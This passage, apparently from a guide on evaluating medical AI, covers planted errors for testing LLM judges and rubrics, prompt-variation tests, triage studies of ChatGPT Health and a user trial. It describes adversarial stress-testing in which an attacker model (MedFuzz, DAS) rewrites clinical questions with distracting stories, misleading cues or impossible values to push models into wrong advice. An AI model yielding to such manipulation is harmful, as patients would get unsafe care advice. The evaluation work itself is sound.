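This test applies simple checks to the methotrexate answers. The four wrong outputs are the "daily" answer, the answer without warnings, the bare referral and the empty string. The last two differ from the correct answer in more than one way, but a good evaluation should still catch them. The harmless edit is the correct answer with "every Tuesday" as the frequency.

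| Check | Wrong outputs flagged | Flags the correct answer? | Paired discrimination | Flags the harmless edit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must be a string | 0 of 4 | No | 0 | No |
| Must not be empty | 1 of 4 | No | 0.25 | No |
| Must contain "once a week" | 3 of 4 | No | 0.75 | Yes |
| Must not contain "daily" | 0 of 4 | Yes | −1 | Yes |
| Flags everything | 4 of 4 | Yes | 0 | Yes |

The string check catches none of the wrong outputs. The search for "once a week" rejects a correct answer that names the day instead, though it otherwise seems to work. The ban on "daily" rejects the correct answer, which contains the word in its warning, and accepts the overdose answer, which uses "once a day".

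When an evaluation gives scores instead of flags, the tester can calculate the proportion of pairs in which the correct version scores higher than the one with the planted error, counting ties as half. This win rate is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect evaluation. Doubling it and subtracting 1 puts it on the same scale as paired discrimination, so a win rate of 0.75 becomes 0.5.

### Rubrics that miss a wrong dose

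Planted errors can expose a gap in a rubric before anyone uses it to compare models. Suppose a tester takes an answer that meets all five criteria of the methotrexate rubric and changes "15 mg once a week" to "150 mg once a week". The answer still earns all 30 points. The critical-error rule doesn't catch the change because it covers only how often the patient takes the drug.

Published rubrics have the same kind of gap. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Another model then inserted one of 13 types of error into each answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study. The researchers scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. On all three benchmarks, the two versions tied more often than either one won. The original answer's win rate was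 0.599 on HealthBench and close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, compared with about eleven on HealthBench.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the planted error would change diagnosis or management. They agreed strongly that dosage errors could do so, but these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics worked best when a criterion named the specific fact that the error changed. Rubric writers can't list every wrong number, though they often anticipate a wrong treatment.

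Two remedies helped but had drawbacks. Adding a criterion for each type of error caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors in a HealthBench subset, but the grader often flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended. Checking each claim against web searches identified and rejected the planted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that had tied. It also rejected claims in 55.3% of the original answers, though some of those rejections may be correct because nobody had verified the originals.

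A rubric item for a dose is better if it includes the number. The item "Gives the dose as 15 mg once a week" would catch both the daily answer and the tenfold overdose.

### Errors in clinical orders

An agent working in a patient's record can make a mistake that never appears in its final answer. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in runs from MedAgentBench, the simulated record system. Two open models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, attempted the 300 MedAgentBench tasks and 15 extra ones about replacing potassium or magnesium. Ghafouri added the extra tasks because only three of the original ones call for a medication order. Each model tried every task twice, for a total of 1,260 runs.

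A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter program that checks each step, for example whether the agent looked up the right patient and the required laboratory result. When no suitable run existed, Ghafouri scripted one from the benchmark's solutions. This gave 193 correct runs, of which the agents produced 137. Of the 34 runs with medication orders, 32 were scripted.

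Ghafouri made 416 copies of these runs with one error each, and 60 with harmless edits. If the final answer mentioned a value that the error had changed, such as a dose, Ghafouri updated the answer to match. Six open models then judged every run under eight combinations of information and instructions, producing 32,112 verdicts.

#### What the judge needs to see

When the judges were given only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Their discrimination was −0.01 for errors that left the answer unchanged, which was unavoidable because both versions looked identical. It was only 0.01 for errors that changed the answer. For example, a reported potassium of 3.9 looks normal without the record, which shows 2.9.

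Adding the agent's requests and orders raised discrimination on unchanged answers to almost 0.5. Adding the record system's responses raised it to 0.81 and cut the false alarm rate to 7%. Across all the errors, adding the responses improved discrimination by 0.39.

Showing judges the agent's reasoning didn't improve the overall result, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. Judges may have relied on the agent's account instead of checking the record, but the experiment can't confirm this. A tester should therefore give the judge the source data first, and add the agent's explanation only if a test with planted errors shows it helps. The choice of instructions mattered much less, changing discrimination by at most 0.10.

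#### What each method caught

This table shows the share of planted errors that each method caught, with the judges seeing the full run:

| Planted error | Number | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
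| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value from the record misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never sent | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

Even with the reference answers, the grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent placed an order without the laboratory check that should come first, because it evaluates only the orders and not the steps before them. An agent that orders potassium without checking the patient's level will sometimes place the correct order by luck.

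The judges caught 95% of skipped checks, but this figure overstates their accuracy. Discrimination on errors of this kind was no higher than 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct twins.

Misreported values were the hardest errors for the judges. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations that came with wrong "safe" verdicts. In nine of them, the judge identified that the value contradicted the record but didn't treat this as a reason to flag the run. A clearer prompt, such as one that defines any misreported result as a failure, might fix that.

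The medically trained MedGemma 27B was a worse judge than Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose model of the same size, with a paired discrimination of 0.73 against 0.81. It also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while no other judge missed any. Using all six judges together raised discrimination only to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors.

The checker and the judges, by contrast, have different weaknesses. A rule-based program cannot detect a wrong code if no rule covers codes, while a judge can overlook a wrong number in a long run. Together they caught 97% of the planted errors without using the reference answers. However, Ghafouri gives no false alarm rate for the combination. The checker could not have raised a false alarm on these correct runs, because only runs that passed it were included.

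The calculation used for the likelihood ratio of a pass also applies to warnings. If 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% were faulty, 63% would be correct.

#### Runs without planted errors

Ghafouri also applied the grader and the checker to the agents' 1,260 original runs. The grader accepted 587, and the checker flagged nine of those (1.5%). In these nine runs, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. So the error that the grader missed in every planted case was rare among the original runs it accepted. The rate could differ with another agent, as it did between Qwen3 32B (2.5%) and gpt-oss (0.7%).

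The judges didn't take part in this comparison, so the study can't show how well they catch agents' own mistakes. Because MedAgentBench doesn't save the orders it acknowledges, Ghafouri could edit an order without rerunning the task. It also means that the judges assessed only proposed orders, and no run shows what a real record system or a pharmacist would have done next.

### Facts missing from a note

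To plant an omission, a tester must start with a complete note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, looked for such notes in two public collections of simulated consultations, one British and one American, where clinicians had written the reference notes. They had a language model compare 98 of the notes with the consultation transcripts. It found material discrepancies in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one.

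Missing facts were the most common problem. Some notes also stated a guess as fact. For example, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

The 100% figure depends on a strict standard and a single model's judgment. The British notes are also brief by design, so it may be that many of the "missing" facts were left out on purpose. But this many discrepancies is still a serious problem for anyone who scores a model against these notes, because a model that recorded everything correctly would lose points for differing from them.

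Fox and colleagues therefore built their own answer key. A model listed the facts in each transcript, three further model calls checked the list, and the team used the list to repair the reference note. For some consultations, the human authors had written down the important facts, and the extraction recovered 646 of those 650 facts. After the repairs, 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check.

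Deleting a fact completely was harder than expected because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the notes. Of 126 attempts, only 71 passed verification. In a methotrexate note, for example, a tester might delete the weekly schedule from the medication list but overlook "continue weekly methotrexate" in the plan.

#### Why judges overlook omissions

The finished set has 500 pairs, and the main evaluation used 495 of them. The faulty note lacks a fact in 293 of these pairs and contains an added or altered one in the other 202. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge, varying whether the prompt mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether they ran it once or eight times.

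The win rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. (Fox and colleagues call this measure paired discrimination as well, but on their scale random guessing would score 0.5.) Two of the designs showed the same gap when run on a Gemini model.

When the judge saw a single note without the correct version for comparison, the best scoring design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. The yes/no judges that also checked for completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes.

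Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the judge can check the words of an added error, but an omission leaves nothing to check. Changing the prompt had little effect. Their company's production judge had an instruction not to count omissions as errors, and deleting it didn't help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, with a false alarm rate of 12.1%. At the standard settings, which gave the judge no room for extended reasoning, software that rewrote prompts automatically found no improvement that held up on new cases.

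#### Listing the facts first

It did help to break "Is anything missing?" into a series of questions that a judge can answer from the text. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways.

In the longer method, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak items and grades the importance of the rest, and then the judge marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. If any critical fact is absent, the program flags the note. This caught 24.6% of the omissions, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. The other method uses one prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then check them, and lets it reason before it answers. It caught 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

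The single prompt cost about 5 cents a note and the longer method 45 cents. The longer method identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, instead of giving only a low score.

On a separate subset of pairs, an ordinary judge had a win rate of 0.57 for omissions. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this only to 0.63, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

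Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit. With about 38 facts per note, one missing fact barely changes the average, which was 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for those with an omission. At the same false alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

Both methods miss most omissions, and they almost always fail when the note also states the missing fact elsewhere. The longer method caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. Some of these omissions may do no harm, since a careful reader could still find the fact, but it was usually under a different heading. The longer method was also poor at spotting added or altered content, with a win rate of 0.66, so it needs a second judge. Physicians aren't necessarily better. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught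 only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions in messages to patients, and about the same share of factual errors.

The researchers sell evaluation tools and designed the longer method themselves. In a blind review of ten cases where the longer method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician on the team sided with the longer method every time. But ten cases is a small sample, and the physician helped build the test. The prompts and constructed notes are public, so others can repeat the main experiment.

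### From planted errors to real ones

A planted error is usually cleaner than a natural one, because the rest of the output is correct. Fox and colleagues measured the difference on 261 real notes from *One note in three* (2026), a companion survey of three commercial AI scribes (programs that draft a note from a recorded visit). The survey had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found no error in the other 174.

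| Method | Planted omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Real notes with no known error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| One prompt that lists the facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

All three methods raised more flags of every kind on the real notes, because real notes leave out more. The fact-by-fact method found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 in the constructed set. The survey may have missed errors, so some of the flags in the last column are probably correct, and those figures are upper limits on the false alarm rate.

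The thresholds did not carry over from the constructed notes to the real ones. The single prompt flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10, which works only if good notes score 10. At least 90% of the complete notes in the constructed set did, but only 56% of the real notes with no known error did. Flagging only scores below 8 gave a detection rate of 32.2% and a false alarm rate of 5.2%. At the original threshold, the false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital would have to set its own threshold using notes from the scribe product it uses.

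Natural errors can also be harder to catch than planted ones. In Mohammadi's customer-support test, one judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a real model ran the agent, the judge caught only 6 of 13 faulty runs, all of which involved stopping too early. Thirteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but the difference could badly distort a corrected error rate. If a judge flags 12% of answers and has a 5% false alarm rate, the corrected error rate would be about 8% using the planted catch rate and 17% using the natural one.

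The wording of a planted error can matter as much as its type. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the agent's replies. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. A test using only the voucher would have suggested that the judge reliably detects false promises. For methotrexate, a tester should therefore plant "once a day", "every morning", "one dose each evening" and "seven times a week" instead of repeating the same phrase in a hundred answers.

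Severity labels need the same caution. Ghafouri assigned them by rule, so a tenfold overdose always got the highest level and a tenfold underdose got the next highest. No clinician reviewed the labels. Only 12 of the 416 errors were at the highest level, and nine of those were overdoses. The judges caught a larger share of the most severe errors, but perhaps only because a tenfold dose is easy to spot.

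Errors that clinicians have found in real outputs are the best addition to a planted set. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* reports that, on German clinical text, replacing the expert panel with a language model judge left 10% of the major or critical errors undetected. A tester who has no collection of clinician-found errors can at least copy mistakes people have made. For methotrexate, these include a pharmacy label that listed a weekly dose as daily and a hospital record that repeated a wrong prescription.

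## Changing the wording, the patient and the run

Evaluators can test the grader by planting errors in answers, and the model by changing the question. A model may recommend weekly methotrexate to one patient but daily methotrexate to another who words the question differently, or even to the same patient asking again an hour later.

Part of the reason is chance. A language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each at random from several likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Turning off the randomness doesn't fully solve this. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work in which accuracy still varied between runs of models set to be deterministic.

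A total score can hide these changes. In an early test, *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, ChatGPT sorted 150 messages by urgency twice and got 140 right each time. But the number of emergencies it sorted correctly rose from 46 to 49, while the number of non-urgent messages it sorted correctly fell from 49 to 46. At least six messages must have received a different label the second time.

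### Five versions of the methotrexate question

Only some changes to a question should alter the advice. The starting question here is "How should I take methotrexate 15 mg for rheumatoid arthritis?"

| Change | What the patient writes | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Got methotrexate 15mg for my RA, do I have it every day or what?" | Gives the same advice |
| Irrelevant detail | Adds "I moved house last month." | Gives the same advice |
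| Social background | Adds "I'm Catholic." | Gives the same advice |
| New allergy | Adds "My face and throat swelled up the last time I took it." | Tells the patient not to take it and to contact the prescriber |
| Worse kidney function | Adds "Yesterday's blood test showed my kidneys are much worse." | Tells the patient to speak to the prescriber before the next dose |

A clinician should decide whether each change ought to alter the answer. "We're trying for a baby" reads like social background, but if the patient takes methotrexate, the advice has to change because the drug can harm a fetus.

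If the advice should stay the same, the tester scores both versions with the same rubric and compares the verdicts pair by pair. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, the model answers both versions correctly in 85, only the original in 8, only the variant in 3, and neither in 4. Accuracy falls from 93% to 88%, but 11 verdicts change. Some of those would have changed without any rewording, so the tester also needs to run the original questions twice. If 6 of 100 verdicts differ between two identical runs, about half of the 11 changes could be run-to-run variation.

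If the advice should change, each version needs its own rubric, and the model passes the pair only if it answers both versions correctly. A model that always writes "once a week", or one that always tells patients to speak to the prescriber first, would average 50% on the original question and the kidney version but pass none of the pairs.

Consistent answers are of little use if they are wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 answered 200 exam questions, each with five styles of prompt. It chose the same wrong option all five times on 77 of the questions.

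### Extra details in a consultation

NOHARM's variants test whether a system gives doctors the same advice when a case changes in ways that shouldn't affect it. For each case, a language model wrote 20 changes, such as an extra item of medical history, and specialists chose ten of them as variants. Every system did worse on the variants, but Wu and colleagues found that performance dropped less for the clinical search tools than for the general-purpose models.

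The size of the decline is hard to interpret, because the supporting graph shows each system's worst F1 score as the number of variants grows. Adding variants can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged, so some decline would appear even if the details made no difference and the answers varied only by chance. Running the unchanged case as many times would show how much of the decline is due to chance. The clinical tools' advantage is more informative, although a tool whose answers vary less from run to run would also look more robust.

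### One sentence about the patient

Testoni and Calixto's comparison is cleaner than the one between IatroBench's patient and doctor versions, which also differ in clinical detail. They added one sentence to each of 2,364 exam questions, giving the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both, without changing the correct option. Nine models answered every version, and three of them also answered free-text versions with and without the sentence on sexual orientation.

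| Model and format | Accuracy on the original | Change with "heterosexual" | Change with "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B, multiple choice | 77.4% | −2.7 points | −7.2 points |
| GPT-5.1, multiple choice | 89.2% | −0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| GPT-5.1, free text | 69.3% | −0.6 points | −3.8 points |

The "heterosexual" version is a control, because any added sentence might distract a model. All nine models lost accuracy on multiple choice with "homosexual", seven of them significantly in the statistical sense. For GPT-5.1, the effect was much smaller on multiple-choice exam questions than in free text. The two versions differed by about 13 of 2,364 questions (about half a percentage point) on multiple choice and by about three percentage points in free text.

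Testoni and Calixto also measured confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how often the model chose the same answer. When the question described the patient as "homosexual", GPT-4.1-mini lost 3.1 points of accuracy, but its confidence barely changed. A hospital that sends only low-confidence answers to a clinician would miss many of these errors. In one free-text answer, GPT-5.1 replaced a correct diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease with HIV-related kidney disease, although nothing in the case suggested HIV. The model's confidence stayed high.

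Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that sexual orientation can be statistically associated with some conditions, so a changed answer doesn't always reflect a stereotype. But a model that takes the association into account should still answer correctly when the other findings are enough to determine the answer.

### Searching for a wording that fails

A tester can have a second model search for a variant that makes the tested model fail, instead of fixing the variants in advance. In 2024, Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz* did this with exam questions. After each correct answer, the second model used the tested model's reasoning to rewrite the question in a way meant to mislead it without changing the right option. In one question about a boy with sickle cell disease, the second model added a poor immigrant family, herbal remedies and a sibling with a different inherited blood disorder. Any doctor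 would consider the sibling's disorder, so such additions can be clinically relevant.

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 74.4% after one attack and 62.2% after four. A score from this kind of test therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, went further with a system called DAS, in which an attacker could make six kinds of change to a question over up to five rounds. It could add distracting stories, misleading cues or impossible test results, double the number of options, replace the right option with "none of the options are correct", or reverse the question to ask which treatment is *not* best. On 100 questions that each model had previously answered correctly, the median model got 94% wrong under attack, and the most robust, o4-mini, got 69% wrong.

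The test began with correct answers only, so scores could only fall, and the attacker adapted to each reply. These figures are therefore not error rates for ordinary use. Reversing the question, which alone made the models fail 60% of the time on average, also changes the right answer. Pan and colleagues class it as a logic puzzle with low clinical plausibility. They argue that a model that fails it is relying on memorised patterns, which may be true, but patients rarely ask which treatment is not best. Data-entry errors and misinformed patients are much more common, and Pan and colleagues rate those changes as highly plausible.

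A second test used 192 open-ended HealthBench cases and only the distracting stories, misleading cues and impossible values. The attacker picked something the model had done right, such as sending a patient to the emergency department, and tried to make it do the opposite. The attacker succeeded in 76% of attempts on average across the six best models. In a separate test of bias, adding one sentence that appealed to, for example, authority or a recent case changed the advice in 81% of scenarios. Changes to the patient's identity, emotional tone or language each changed it in about 24%. The attacker chose the version it predicted would work, so these rates also come from a search for failures.

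For methotrexate, a realistic attack would be "The label on my box says one dose daily, so that's right, isn't it?" At least one real patient followed such a label. A good answer still gives the dose as once a week and advises the patient to call the pharmacy about the label before taking any more.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its advice on how urgently patients should seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether the patient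 faced a barrier to care such as poor insurance, and whether the prompt included a misleading remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

That made 960 prompts. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the right level for each vignette, or two adjacent levels if both were reasonable.

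ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, or 52%. All 64 came from two scenarios, a severe asthma attack (28 errors) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood (5 errors). The chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Including these would lower the rate to 17%, so the 52% shows a serious weakness in particular cases but doesn't measure how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general.

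The misleading remarks had the clearest effect of the four conditions. In cases with two reasonable triage levels, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with a remark and 3.3% without one. Most of the shifted advice was still acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the data were compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

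Adding test results produced some of the most worrying changes. The chatbot sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department all 16 times when given only the symptoms, but only 11 times out of 16 when also given blood results that confirmed the condition. In another scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although normal blood tests don't make a suicidal patient safer.

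OpenAI disputed the method, and a spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that the chatbot is meant for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions, and that it was still improving the product before a wider release. The objection is partly valid, because the prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four levels without asking any questions first.

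#### Later tests with newer models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They varied the wording and the form of the answer separately. Here is how often the models' advice on the four emergency vignettes fell below "emergency department now":

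| Wording | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as an error was only one urgency level too low. Typical advice to the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms was to check blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the results were high or the patient couldn't check. The language models that graded the answers had to reduce this to one level, and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". That level omits both the urgency of the advice and the condition for going to the emergency department. The plan's safety depends on whether the patient has a meter and follows the instructions.

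The answer format doesn't always affect results in the same direction. In an earlier experiment by the same group, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma case in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 multiple-choice ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues originally concluded that natural conversation restores performance, but withdrew that general claim after the second experiment.

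Part of the dispute is medical. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers disagreed with the original study's conclusion that the asthma patient needed the emergency department, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in such cases. More physicians would have to judge the asthma vignettes to settle this. Until then, the 52% figure is open to challenge, because 28 of the 33 errors concern asthma.

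Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, looked at a different cause. A model might recognise the danger but be too reluctant to send people to hospital. They asked models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. The probability at which a model should refer a patient depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary visit:

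```
refer if probability > 1 / (1 + cost ratio)
```

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, the model should refer anyone whose probability of having an emergency is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

On the vignettes from the original study, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of emergencies without being told how serious a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral. They also sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to the emergency department, compared with about 10% for ChatGPT Health. GPT-5-mini, the model reported to run ChatGPT Health at the time, caught roughly 50% more emergencies when told that missing one was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, with no rise in unnecessary referrals.

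Testers can also make a change that *should* alter advice, such as raising the stated harm of a missed emergency step by step, and check that referrals increase. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely, while Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but by less than instructed.

Neither group retested ChatGPT Health itself, and the version from January is no longer available. The newer models' results are encouraging, but they don't show how the current product behaves.

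### Running the same question again

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each of their 960 prompts once, so a difference between two answers could be due to the changed detail or to chance. Running each prompt several times makes it possible to tell which. Three useful ways to report the results are the average score, the worst result across runs, and the share of cases that the model answers acceptably every time.

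Suppose a model's answers are acceptable 95% of the time. If the runs were independent and every case equally hard, the chance of five acceptable answers in a row would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly a quarter of patients who asked five times would get at least one bad answer. But cases aren't equally hard. A model that has learned the weekly schedule well will probably get it right every time, while one that has learned something false may repeat it every time. Here are three models with the same average on 100 cases:

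| How the errors fall | Average | Acceptable on all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every case has a 95% chance on each run | 95% | 77% |
| 80 cases always acceptable, 20 acceptable three times in four | 95% | 85% |
| 95 cases always acceptable, 5 never | 95% | 95% |

Real models probably fall between the first and last rows of the table. In NOHARM, results on different versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85, and identical prompts should produce results at least as similar. A second run or a second model might catch an occasional mistake, but rerunning the last model in the table won't help with the five cases it always gets wrong.

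The worst of several runs matters most when one bad answer could be fatal. Wang and colleagues ran 60 of their cases ten times on each model and calculated the expected worst score among *k* randomly chosen runs. For example, if nine methotrexate answers score 1 and one scores 0.2, the average is 0.92. Five runs chosen from the ten have a 50% chance of including the bad one:

```
worst of 5 = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6
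```

The worst of the ten scores is 0.2. In Wang and colleagues' test, MedGPT's score at *k* = 10 was about a third lower than its average, while the scores for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B were about two thirds lower than theirs. These figures are comparable only at the same *k*, because more runs give a model more chances to fail.

Even an average score can vary enough between identical runs to affect a comparison. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models back their clinical claims with exact quotes. On one measure, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 in three identical rounds. A developer who had changed the prompt between the first two rounds could easily have credited the 8.5-point gain to the new prompt.

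When the output is an order, the tester should compare the drug, dose and frequency between runs as well as the verdicts, because two failed orders get the same verdict even if one has a tenfold overdose and the other is only missing a date. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that an earlier study reran a clinical agent three times but compared only whether it completed the task.

Five runs are still too few to find a rare error. If a model recommends daily methotrexate in 1% of its answers to a question, five runs will miss the error 95% of the time, and 100 runs will miss it 37% of the time. For the few questions where a single wrong word could kill, it is worth running each wording several hundred times and having a judge screen the answers for that error, provided the judge has already caught planted versions of it.

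## Testing with patients and clinicians

A patient can take the wrong dose even if the model answers correctly on every run. The patient might forget to mention arthritis, misread "Monday" as "morning", or follow a pharmacy label marked "once daily" instead of the chatbot's answer. Measuring how often this happens requires tests with people.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial on this problem, run by researchers at Oxford in 2024. The trial used ten everyday scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

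The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, each played the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

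When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in at most 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in 47.0%, a figure VentureBeat quotes from the study, which made them a little under 40% more likely to name a relevant condition than the people using models. VentureBeat puts the difference at 76% because it treats the study's odds ratio of 1.76 as a ratio of probabilities.

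The differences were smaller for level of care. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time and their users at most 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety than naming the condition, because someone who goes to the emergency department can get help without knowing what a subarachnoid haemorrhage is. In this trial, the models gave people no detectable help in choosing where to go and made them worse at explaining why.

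### Where the right answer got lost

The conversations show at which point people lost the correct condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because users left out information. Bean and colleagues reviewed 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant given the gallstones scenario mentioned stomach pain, vomiting and takeaway food, but not where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed.

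In another scenario, two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important sign of bleeding around the brain, though Bean and colleagues present the different answers as inconsistency. A good assistant would have asked the first user whether the headache came on suddenly.

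The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. A rubric that gives credit for mentioning the right condition anywhere in the answer would miss this failure.

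Recruiting people takes time, which a tester could save by having another model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their success on a given scenario had no relationship to how well real people did on it. Exam questions were no better as a substitute for real people. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on MedQA questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

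### How much the trial says about newer models

The data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may be better at getting missing details from users. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI said that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version. That could reduce the errors caused by incomplete messages, but it wouldn't necessarily help people choose among the conditions a model suggests. There seems to be no published repeat of the trial with newer models, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

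The participants also weren't ill. They received £2.25 to act out a scenario, and a person in real pain might describe it more carefully, or be too frightened to. I expect the percentages would change with real patients, but information could still be lost at the same two points.

A tester can check some of the relevant behaviour before recruiting anyone. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) examines whether a model asks the key questions first and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan, such as taking a dose of methotrexate every morning.

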